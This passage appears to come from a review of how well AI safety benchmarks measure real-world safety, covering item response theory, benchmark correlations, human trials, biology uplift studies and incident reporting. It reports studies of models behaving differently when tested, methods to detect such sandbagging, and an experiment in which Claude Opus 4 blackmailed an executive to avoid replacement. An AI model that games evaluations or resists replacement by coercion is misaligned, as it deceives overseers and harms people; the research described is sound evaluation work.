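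An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores by building a more capable model, and present the gain in capability as progress on safety.

General ability can also make two safety benchmarks agree with each other. If two benchmarks correlate at *r* with each other and at *g₁* and *g₂* with general ability, the correlation that remains after allowing for ability is

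(*r* − *g₁g₂*) / √((1 − *g₁*²)(1 − *g₂*²)).

Suppose *g₁* and *g₂* are both 0.8. If *r* is 0.64, the remaining correlation is zero, and the apparent agreement comes entirely from ability. If *r* is 0.75, the remaining correlation is about 0.31.

Desai and colleagues did not make such an adjustment, and acknowledge that one dominant dimension of ability may affect many of their correlations. They found that ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. The average difference was only 0.04, and the direction of the correlations with capability varied, with more capable models doing worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, WMDP, tests for hazardous knowledge about weapons, which a capable model is more likely to have.

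Researchers disagree about how to allow for ability. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main hidden factor extracted from benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size. His method estimates several capabilities from each model's size and treats benchmark scores as noisy measurements of those capabilities. He reports that, on public results from ability tests, it fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis and predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an approach based on scaling laws (formulas that relate performance to size). He did not apply it to safety benchmarks.

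A safety score that rises with a model's capability may still be accurate. A chatbot has to understand a hint about self-harm before it can respond well, so a more capable chatbot may be safer in this respect. A laboratory could test whether the benchmark measures anything besides capability by comparing models of similar capability that had different safety training.

### Item response theory

A ranking discards the information about which items each model passed. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, keeps that information. Its simplest version, with one parameter per item, is the formula that Keller and colleagues used, rearranged to give a probability:

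P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

In a safety test, "correct" means a safe response and "ability" means a tendency to give one. The table shows the chance of a safe response for two invented chatbots.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Chatbot with ability 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% |

Desai and colleagues used the formula on 37 benchmarks to check their findings item by item. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then predicted the fifth of the responses they had held back. To judge the predictions, they measured the chance that the formula gives a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one.

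For benchmarks with the same label, using separate abilities improved this measure by only 0.012 for capability and by 0.032 for safety, which fits the weaker correlations between the safety benchmarks' rankings. The improvement was largest for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, at 0.062, but this figure may exaggerate how separate the two concepts are. A single ability in the formula can only raise the chance of passing every item, so it can't represent a tendency to refuse that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem, but do not mention doing so for over-refusal.

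### Eight safety benchmarks and three dimensions

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a fuller version of the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Their formula multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a second parameter, discrimination, which is high if an item sharply separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of dimensions behind the eight abilities.

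One dimension explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The final analysis used three dimensions, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table lists the benchmarks in each group and how each one scores responses.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model |
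| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Similarity measure, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal, correlated at 0.89, so they are largely redundant. OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models on answering harmless requests, measures the opposite end of the same dimension, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

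The table also suggests that the three groups may reflect how the benchmarks score responses. All four benchmarks in the first group use a language model as grader, both in the third use text matching, and the remaining two use other programs. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a benchmark's subject from that of its scoring method. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests, so its place beside TruthfulQA is surprising if the dimension is truthfulness. Scoring method is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard occur among benchmarks that all use a language model grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their names for the dimensions as summaries of the pattern, not as established constructs.

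The estimate of three dimensions is also uncertain. One criterion favoured two, and adding a third improved predictions less than half as much as adding the second. The paper considers it well established only that there are at least two.

Even two dimensions are hard to combine into a single safety score. If a laboratory averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, part of what the first two measure cancels against the third, and a chatbot can still raise its average by refusing everything more often. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard gives a coherent measure of strictness, but a high value then means that the chatbot refuses a lot, which isn't the same as being safe. The weights in any combined score therefore depend on how much its makers object to harmful answers and to needless refusals.

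### Does one refusal benchmark measure one thing?

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single trait. They started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public model comparison run at Stanford. On three of the four, models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67%, separated the 81 models.

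HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A formula that gave each model a separate ability score for each type of request predicted held-back responses better than one that gave each model a single score. Using separate scores raised the probability that the formula assigned to the model's actual response on a typical item from about 72% to 77%. Scores on copyright requests were the least related to the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model has memorised it as well as on whether it refuses.

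When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests raised the typical probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%. The improvement occurred in all five of their data splits, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is small, and the two abilities correlated at 0.79, so for many purposes a laboratory could treat the remaining items as measuring one trait.

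They also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they found it in 13 of 398 items when they assumed one overall ability, but in only one item when they assumed a separate ability for each type of request. Combining unlike tasks into one overall score may therefore have created apparent differences between the developers. However, the comparison involved only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and using separate abilities could have hidden real differences.

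Other benchmarks also mix different kinds of items. Ai2, an AI research institute, used a related method on WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. Results on the harmful requests were more closely associated with safety, while results on the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning.

### Short and adaptive tests

An evaluator learns most about a model from items that the model has an even chance of passing. In the version with discrimination *a*, the information from an item is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing. An item with *a* = 2 and *P* = 0.5 gives 1 unit of information. An item with *a* = 1 that the model passes 98% of the time gives about 0.02, so an evaluator would need about fifty items like this to learn as much as from one item of the first kind.

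Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 items, one for each dimension, using less than 2% of the original items in total. On models that they had not used to choose the items, the tests' error was lower than that of random 25-item sets by 24% on refusal strictness, 15% on truthfulness and 3% on contextual harm. The items left out are therefore still useful, since 25 random items do nearly as well as the chosen ones on contextual harm.

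An adaptive test chooses items for each model. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats. After about ten items on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, the estimated score had 18% to 34% less error than with ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full benchmark. But with 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

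Such tests suit a developer who wants to check every new version of a chatbot during training, but they are less well suited to finding rare failures. The method leaves out requests that almost every model refuses because they contribute little to a ranking, yet a regulator may need to know about the one model that complies. The method also saves effort only after a first stage, which took about a million responses here, and new models may require another.

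Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that these estimates may be unreliable, because AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which psychologists designed the standard methods. AI studies typically have thousands of items and a few hundred test-takers, whereas human studies have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by fitting the formula separately to two halves of their models. The 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

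*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found adaptive testing effective on safety benchmarks, even though nearly all models pass many of the items. It rejects validating one safety benchmark by its agreement with others, on the grounds that they concern different harms rather than one underlying competence. That is a good reason not to require high correlations between all safety benchmarks, but two benchmarks meant to measure refusal of the same kind of request should still agree.

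### Detecting models that change their behaviour in tests

The same formula can identify suspicious patterns of responses. If a chatbot of ability 0 passes only one of two items, with difficulties −2 and 2, it is about 55 times as likely to have passed the easy one as the hard one. Both outcomes give a total score of one out of two, so the total can't distinguish them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such patterns to look for sandbagging. Sandbagging usually means deliberately doing badly on a test, but here a prompt told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution, which raised their refusal scores. Some models applied the instruction to every item, some only to their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag the most unusual 10% of ordinary models, which fixed the false alarm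 rate at 10%.

| Extra caution | Detected by unusual pattern |
|---|---|
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 runs (97%) |
| Only in the weakest category | 28 of 31 runs (90%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 runs (35%) |

A model that is cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model that is safer. Comparing each model's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier ability flagged 84% of these cautious models. The two checks together detected between 94% and 97% of runs of each type. Their combined false alarm rate must be at least 10%, because either check can raise an alarm.

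At these rates, if 5% of models changed their behaviour in this way, at most about a third of alarms would be correct. The comparison with earlier results also depends on the model having behaved honestly in the earlier tests. If it has been unusually cautious in every test since its release, there is no change to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they tested only models acting on a prompt, and that a model trained to avoid detection would probably be harder to catch.

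A related check compares individual responses with earlier ones to see whether a provider has changed the model behind a service. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.0% for ordinary repeats. A laboratory that compared benchmarks using scores from different months would have unknowingly compared two different systems.

### Translated safety tests

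A translated benchmark is a second benchmark that ought to measure the same thing as the first. If a chatbot gives more unsafe replies in Swahili than in English, its safety training may not carry over well, or the Swahili prompts may be faulty. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these explanations by adding terms to the item response formula. The chance of a safe reply is

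P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])).

Here *θ* is the model's general robustness and *δ* is how much that robustness changes in a given language. The prompt's difficulty in English is *β*, the general difficulty of the language is *γ*, and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language is *τ*. Discrimination is *a*, as before.

Suppose *a* is 1, *θ* is 3, *β* is 1 and *δ* is 0. In English, where the language terms are all zero, the chance of a safe reply is 88%. If *γ* is 0.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 82%. If this prompt's translation is also confusing enough to make *τ* 1.5, the chance falls to 50%, though the model itself is no less robust.

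Researchers can tell the terms apart by comparing many models and prompts. *τ* is high for a Swahili prompt if nearly every model does worse on it, and *δ* is low for a model if it alone does worse across all the Swahili prompts. The comparison needs some prompts as fixed points, so Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 that behaved most similarly in all languages. The method can't show whether a language is difficult or the translator made every prompt slightly worse, because *γ* would include both effects.

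They tested 61 configurations of models from five developers on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each prompt. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but some of the most extreme values came from severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed. Other extreme prompts had perfect translations and seemed to depend on culture or on particular concepts. A high *τ* is therefore a reason to have someone who speaks the language read the prompt, because *τ* alone doesn't show the cause.

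English was the most unsafe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. That count overstates how widespread the pattern is, because many configurations are the same model with different sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 are versions of xAI's Grok. The Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand a prompt could make a reply look like a safe refusal, but the researchers found such failures in only 2.2% of the Grok replies they checked.

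Translators of human tests have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) cites procedures for international school assessments such as PISA that remove items whose difficulty shifts in translation. Evaluators of AI safety should be slower to remove such items. If a correctly translated Bengali prompt gets unsafe answers from every chatbot, it has exposed a danger to Bengali speakers, and dropping it would hide that danger by making the chatbots look equally safe in each language.

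Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the studies described above. However, MultiJail contains only harmful requests, does not test over-refusal or truthfulness, and uses the same grader throughout. Its results could therefore reflect a single dimension of refusal even if a wider set of benchmarks has several dimensions. On XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, the evidence for one dimension was borderline.

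### What a correlation can establish

A weak correlation between two benchmarks may come from noise. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities. If both have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect underlying correlation would show up as a correlation of about 0.5. Before concluding that two benchmarks measure different things, a laboratory should run each one twice and check how closely its two sets of results agree.

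The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Desai and colleagues' sample ranges from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Nearly any two tests of language skill will rank the largest of these models above the smallest, but they may rank the five best models, which a buyer is likely to compare, in completely different orders. A high correlation across such a range is therefore weak evidence that either benchmark can help a buyer choose among the best models.

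Rank correlations also ignore the level of the scores, which matters to a regulator with a fixed pass mark. Two benchmarks can rank three chatbots identically even when one gives them unsafe rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and the other gives them 10%, 20% and 30%.

Disagreement between benchmarks can be useful when none of these reasons explains it. Refusal and over-refusal tests conflict because a chatbot can err either by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, so reporting both scores gives a fuller account than a single number. Agreement is most convincing when the benchmarks share few sources of error and when it also holds among models of similar ability.

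Agreement between benchmarks does not show that their scores track harm, even when independent teams built them. Two teams might both count a reply to a suicidal user as safe whenever it gives a crisis number, because professional guidelines recommend giving one, and their scores could then correlate almost perfectly. If many users close the conversation as soon as they see the number, both benchmarks would give higher scores to the chatbots that cause the most users to leave, and a third benchmark that disagreed with them might measure harm better.

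## Comparing test scores with real use and real harm

A laboratory has to observe real users to find out whether people close the conversation when they see a crisis number. A benchmark contains messages and replies, so it leaves out what people choose to tell a chatbot and what they do with its answer. Several recent trials have measured how much these omissions matter.

### Models alone and people using models

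*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes an Oxford trial led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers. The 1,298 participants read medical scenarios, tried to identify what might be wrong and decided what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not adopt a correct suggestion from the model. When a language model played the participants, the figure was about 61%, so the simulation also greatly overestimated how well people did. None of the participants was actually ill, and newer models may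 ask better follow-up questions.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) looked more closely at where such gaps come from. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, the general knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked online workers to answer the questions with help from one of the models, and paid them a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

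On average, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, and by 10 points when the models could answer freely. A laboratory could therefore roughly halve the difference by letting models answer freely, without recruiting participants.

The difference between the two models also shrank when people used them. Answering freely on its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. People using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried the question themselves. Users often gave the chatbot less information than the benchmark does, which lowered GPT-4o's scores in mathematics. They also noticed some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

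The models' scores also didn't reliably show which questions users would get wrong with a model's help. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with a user was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimate that it would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users had made no difference, so noise explains little of the shortfall. Their study measured accuracy on exam questions, not harm, but the results of health advice also depend on what people ask and whether they accept the answer.

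### Simulated users

Because trials with people are expensive, many developers have a language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can handle requests from a shop's customers. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least realistic as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

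Simulated users also differ from people when they give feedback. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. People gave varied judgements on eight aspects of quality, while the simulators were uniformly more positive. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. A laboratory that asks simulated users whether a chatbot's reply helped them will therefore probably get too favourable an answer.

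Simulation can still show where to look for problems. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps patients choose an antidepressant. The chatbot identified the right medical concept 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with good health literacy, but 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. The gap might be larger or smaller for real patients, and the study recommends clinical validation in the groups that the chatbot serves badly.

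A laboratory can calibrate a simulator against people, as it would an automated grader. After Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. The laboratory would need new human data before relying on either a simulator or a grader for a different population or subject.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

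Developers use written biology tests to help judge whether a model could enable an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

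For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors did not know which group had submitted the samples.

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

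The researchers therefore combined all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more participants completed the step with models than without. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial does not establish it.

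The same generation of models gave novices much more help on written and computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with language models. This is about a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7% and experts without them scored 22.2%.

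The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.62, is below 3.4. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the physical work may not explain the whole difference. One of the written sets, a virology design problem, showed no benefit from models (53.4% with them and 58.2% without). Everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper, which suggests that models may have helped on the other sets partly by finding information.

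Models working alone also outscored novices using them on many of the written tests. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. A developer who reports only the model's own score may therefore overstate what an untrained user can achieve with it, even on written tests.

Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap between tests and laboratory work. Experts write the questions for many biology benchmarks in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better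 than text.

If poor technique was the main reason, practised users could get more from the same models. But participants who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this comparison.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models are considerably more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. A regulator can use the trial as evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't translate directly into laboratory success, but not as evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

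### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Trials with people are slow, so Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper way to relate a score to real use. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category of harm by the share of real requests in that category:

expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, the benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged ChatGPT conversations. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model.

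| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Expected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

These figures differ from the paper's main table, which gives 1.15 × 10⁻² for violence and 1.2 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. Applying the formula to the refusal rates in that table gives about 1.5 × 10⁻³ for violence and 9.0 × 10⁻³ for sexual content. The discrepancy arises because the main table has both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories swapped, as the appendix shows. The table above uses the appendix's rates.

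The model refuses violent and sexual requests at similar rates, but its expected number of failures is nearly ten times as high for sexual content because people ask for it more often. Yu and colleagues' claim that weighting by request frequency preserves the ranking of models is true within a category but not for the total. Claude 3 Opus looks safer than Llama 3 8B when the four categories count equally, with an average refusal rate of 85.1% compared with 82.9%. But Opus refuses a smaller share of sexual requests than Llama, and its expected total is about 20,000 failures per million requests, compared with 13,700 for Llama.

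The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests. Real requests may be milder, and some that WildChat counts as sexual content may be ordinary fiction. AIR 2024 has a middle score for ambiguous replies, which the formula counts as failures. The prevalence figures may not apply to other groups of users. However, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is close to WildChat's figure for self-harm.

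Exposure also leaves out severity. The table has about a thousand sexual-content failures for each self-harm failure, so which category deserves attention first depends on whether a self-harm failure is more than about a thousand times as serious as a sexual-content failure.

Yu and colleagues estimate what a model's copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service in damages. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of relevant requests (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result, which they present only as an illustration, is on the order of $10,000 a year. However, $31,591 is the centre of the awards on a logarithmic scale, while an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards raise. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread they report,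 the average is about 13 times higher and the estimate exceeds $100,000 a year.

### Teenagers and three chatbots

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. The prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and longer exchanges. A language model grades the replies on five skills from a scale for therapists who treat young people. They estimate each chatbot's potential harm, which they call its burden, by multiplying the estimated number of interactions by the severity of the scenario and by how far the replies fall short. The table gives their results for suicide attempts that caused injury. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

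| Model | Platform share | Replies below "good" | Interactions per month | Burden | Burden per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.52 |

The reported total burden from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave the same share of replies below "good". The difference comes from ChatGPT's reach, which is about 20 times Claude's. GPT-5.6 Sol's burden per interaction is about a third lower, so on these figures the total burden would rise if all of ChatGPT's teenage users moved to Claude. The total may help a regulator decide which company to contact first, but a parent choosing between chatbots needs the burden per interaction.

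The Gemini row is inconsistent because a 10% share does not give 14,000 interactions. A 23% share would, if the column counts only replies below "good". The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 holds either way, because both have the same rate of replies below "good".

Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers consult a chatbot and used a school survey to estimate what the conversations are about, without observing any conversations. The survey measures how many students have had an experience, such as attempting suicide, but not how often they discuss it with a chatbot, which could be every day or never. Yu and colleagues caution that the burden does not estimate how many people come to harm.

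The grader adds further uncertainty. It matched an expert exactly on 77% of 30 replies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 88%. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred a meaning that the message did not state. Teenagers who only hint at self-harm write messages of this kind. The 23% disagreement rate is also larger than the 12.5% of replies that the grader rated below "good". Not every disagreement would move a reply across that threshold, but a few that did could change the 12.5% figure considerably.

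### Conversation logs and incident reports

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of its use. They argue that benchmarks can measure only the outputs, and call for field tests of ordinary use in real settings. As a position paper, it offers no data on how well such tests predict harm.

Field studies can also fail to measure the outcome that matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and similarly safe, and more of the agents' users felt prepared. Neither finding shows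 whether anyone's health improved.

Serious harm is usually too rare for a trial of that size. If it affects 1 in 10,000 users of one chatbot and 2 in 10,000 of another, a trial would need about 235,000 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Developers' conversation logs are large and contain messages that no benchmark author thought of, but they rarely show what a user did afterwards. Finding the relevant messages is also hard. If 500 of a million messages concern self-harm, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity will find 450 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Only about 4% of its flags will be correct, so people have to read a sample before using the count.

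Incident reports record actual harm, but only if somebody notices it, connects it to a chatbot and reports it. Many cases can be lost at these steps. In the copyright figures that Yu and colleagues use as an illustration, US copyright owners filed 3,944 federal lawsuits in a year, compared with roughly two million takedown notices, or about one lawsuit for every 500 notices. Even in medicine, which has long-established reporting systems, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies.

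An absence of incident reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. If each serious incident has a 5% chance of becoming public, 59 incidents must occur before the chance of at least one report reaches 95%. METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is good evidence against frequent and obvious failures, but much weaker evidence against failures that are rare or that nobody would trace to the model.

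Comparing the number of reports of harm for two chatbots is misleading unless you know how many people use each and for what. A chatbot popular with people in crisis may appear in more reports even if it gives better advice. Journalists may also write more about a famous product.

Two independent sources can give a rough estimate of the unreported cases. Suppose hospitals record 40 incidents, a developer records 30, and six appear in both lists. The developer recorded six of the hospitals' 40, or 15%. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, there were about 200, of which the two lists contain only 64. The estimate will be too low if the same publicity brings cases to both lists.

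### When a model recognises a test

Even a benchmark of realistic messages could mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

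Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. These figures don't prove that recognising the test prevented blackmail, because the experiment did not control what the model believed. Whatever led it towards blackmail in some runs may also have led it to call the situation real.

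Researchers can use a prompt to set whether a model believes it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this in their 2026 sandbagging study, but their prompt also asked for caution, so the study can't show whether awareness of the test alone raises refusal scores. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell one group of models only that they were being tested, tell another that they were talking to a real user, and keep everything else the same.

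The possible error is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of test items that a model recognises, *t* its failure rate on those items and *u* its failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is

*at* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose a chatbot recognises 80% of a benchmark's items as tests, and fails on 1% of those and 5% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 1.8%. In real use, if it never mistakes a user for a tester, it will fail 5% of the time. Adding more items of the same kind would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

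A laboratory can make test items harder for a model to recognise as tests by building them from logged conversations, with users' permission and without identifying details. It can also ask the model afterwards which items looked like tests, and compare its failure rates on those items and the rest. This check works only if the model reports accurately which items it recognised, and a model that can hide its goals from an assessment might also hide this.

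## From policy goals to test items and pass marks

A regulator needs a score that predicts real behaviour, but somebody also has to decide which behaviour matters and how much of it is acceptable. Laws usually state their aims in words such as "appropriate" and leave others to set the numbers.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks several times without naming one. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The European Commission must work with organisations such as metrology authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring both.

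Article 51 concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A developer takes on extra duties if its model has "high-impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A fixed score would soon stop matching that definition, because the most advanced models keep changing.

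The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Operations are much easier to count than capabilities are to measure, but the count is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says that Article 51 already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. However, the only number in the Article is the computing threshold, so an official who relied on benchmarks instead would have to choose both the tests and the pass mark.

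Article 51 is about what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from November, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. A model that could explain how to make a poison but reliably withholds the method would score high on a test of dangerous capability and low on a test of propensity to cause harm, so a policy has to specify which of the two it is about.

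### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming about an AI system, what the benchmark tested, and whether the evidence connects the two. They distinguish constructs, such as intelligence, from criteria, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

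They list five types of validity. The table applies their questions to the self-harm benchmark.

| Type of validity | Question | Evidence the laboratory could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover all the relevant cases? | Clinicians and former users compare the items with real conversations |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a validated standard? | Comparison with expert ratings or recorded outcomes |
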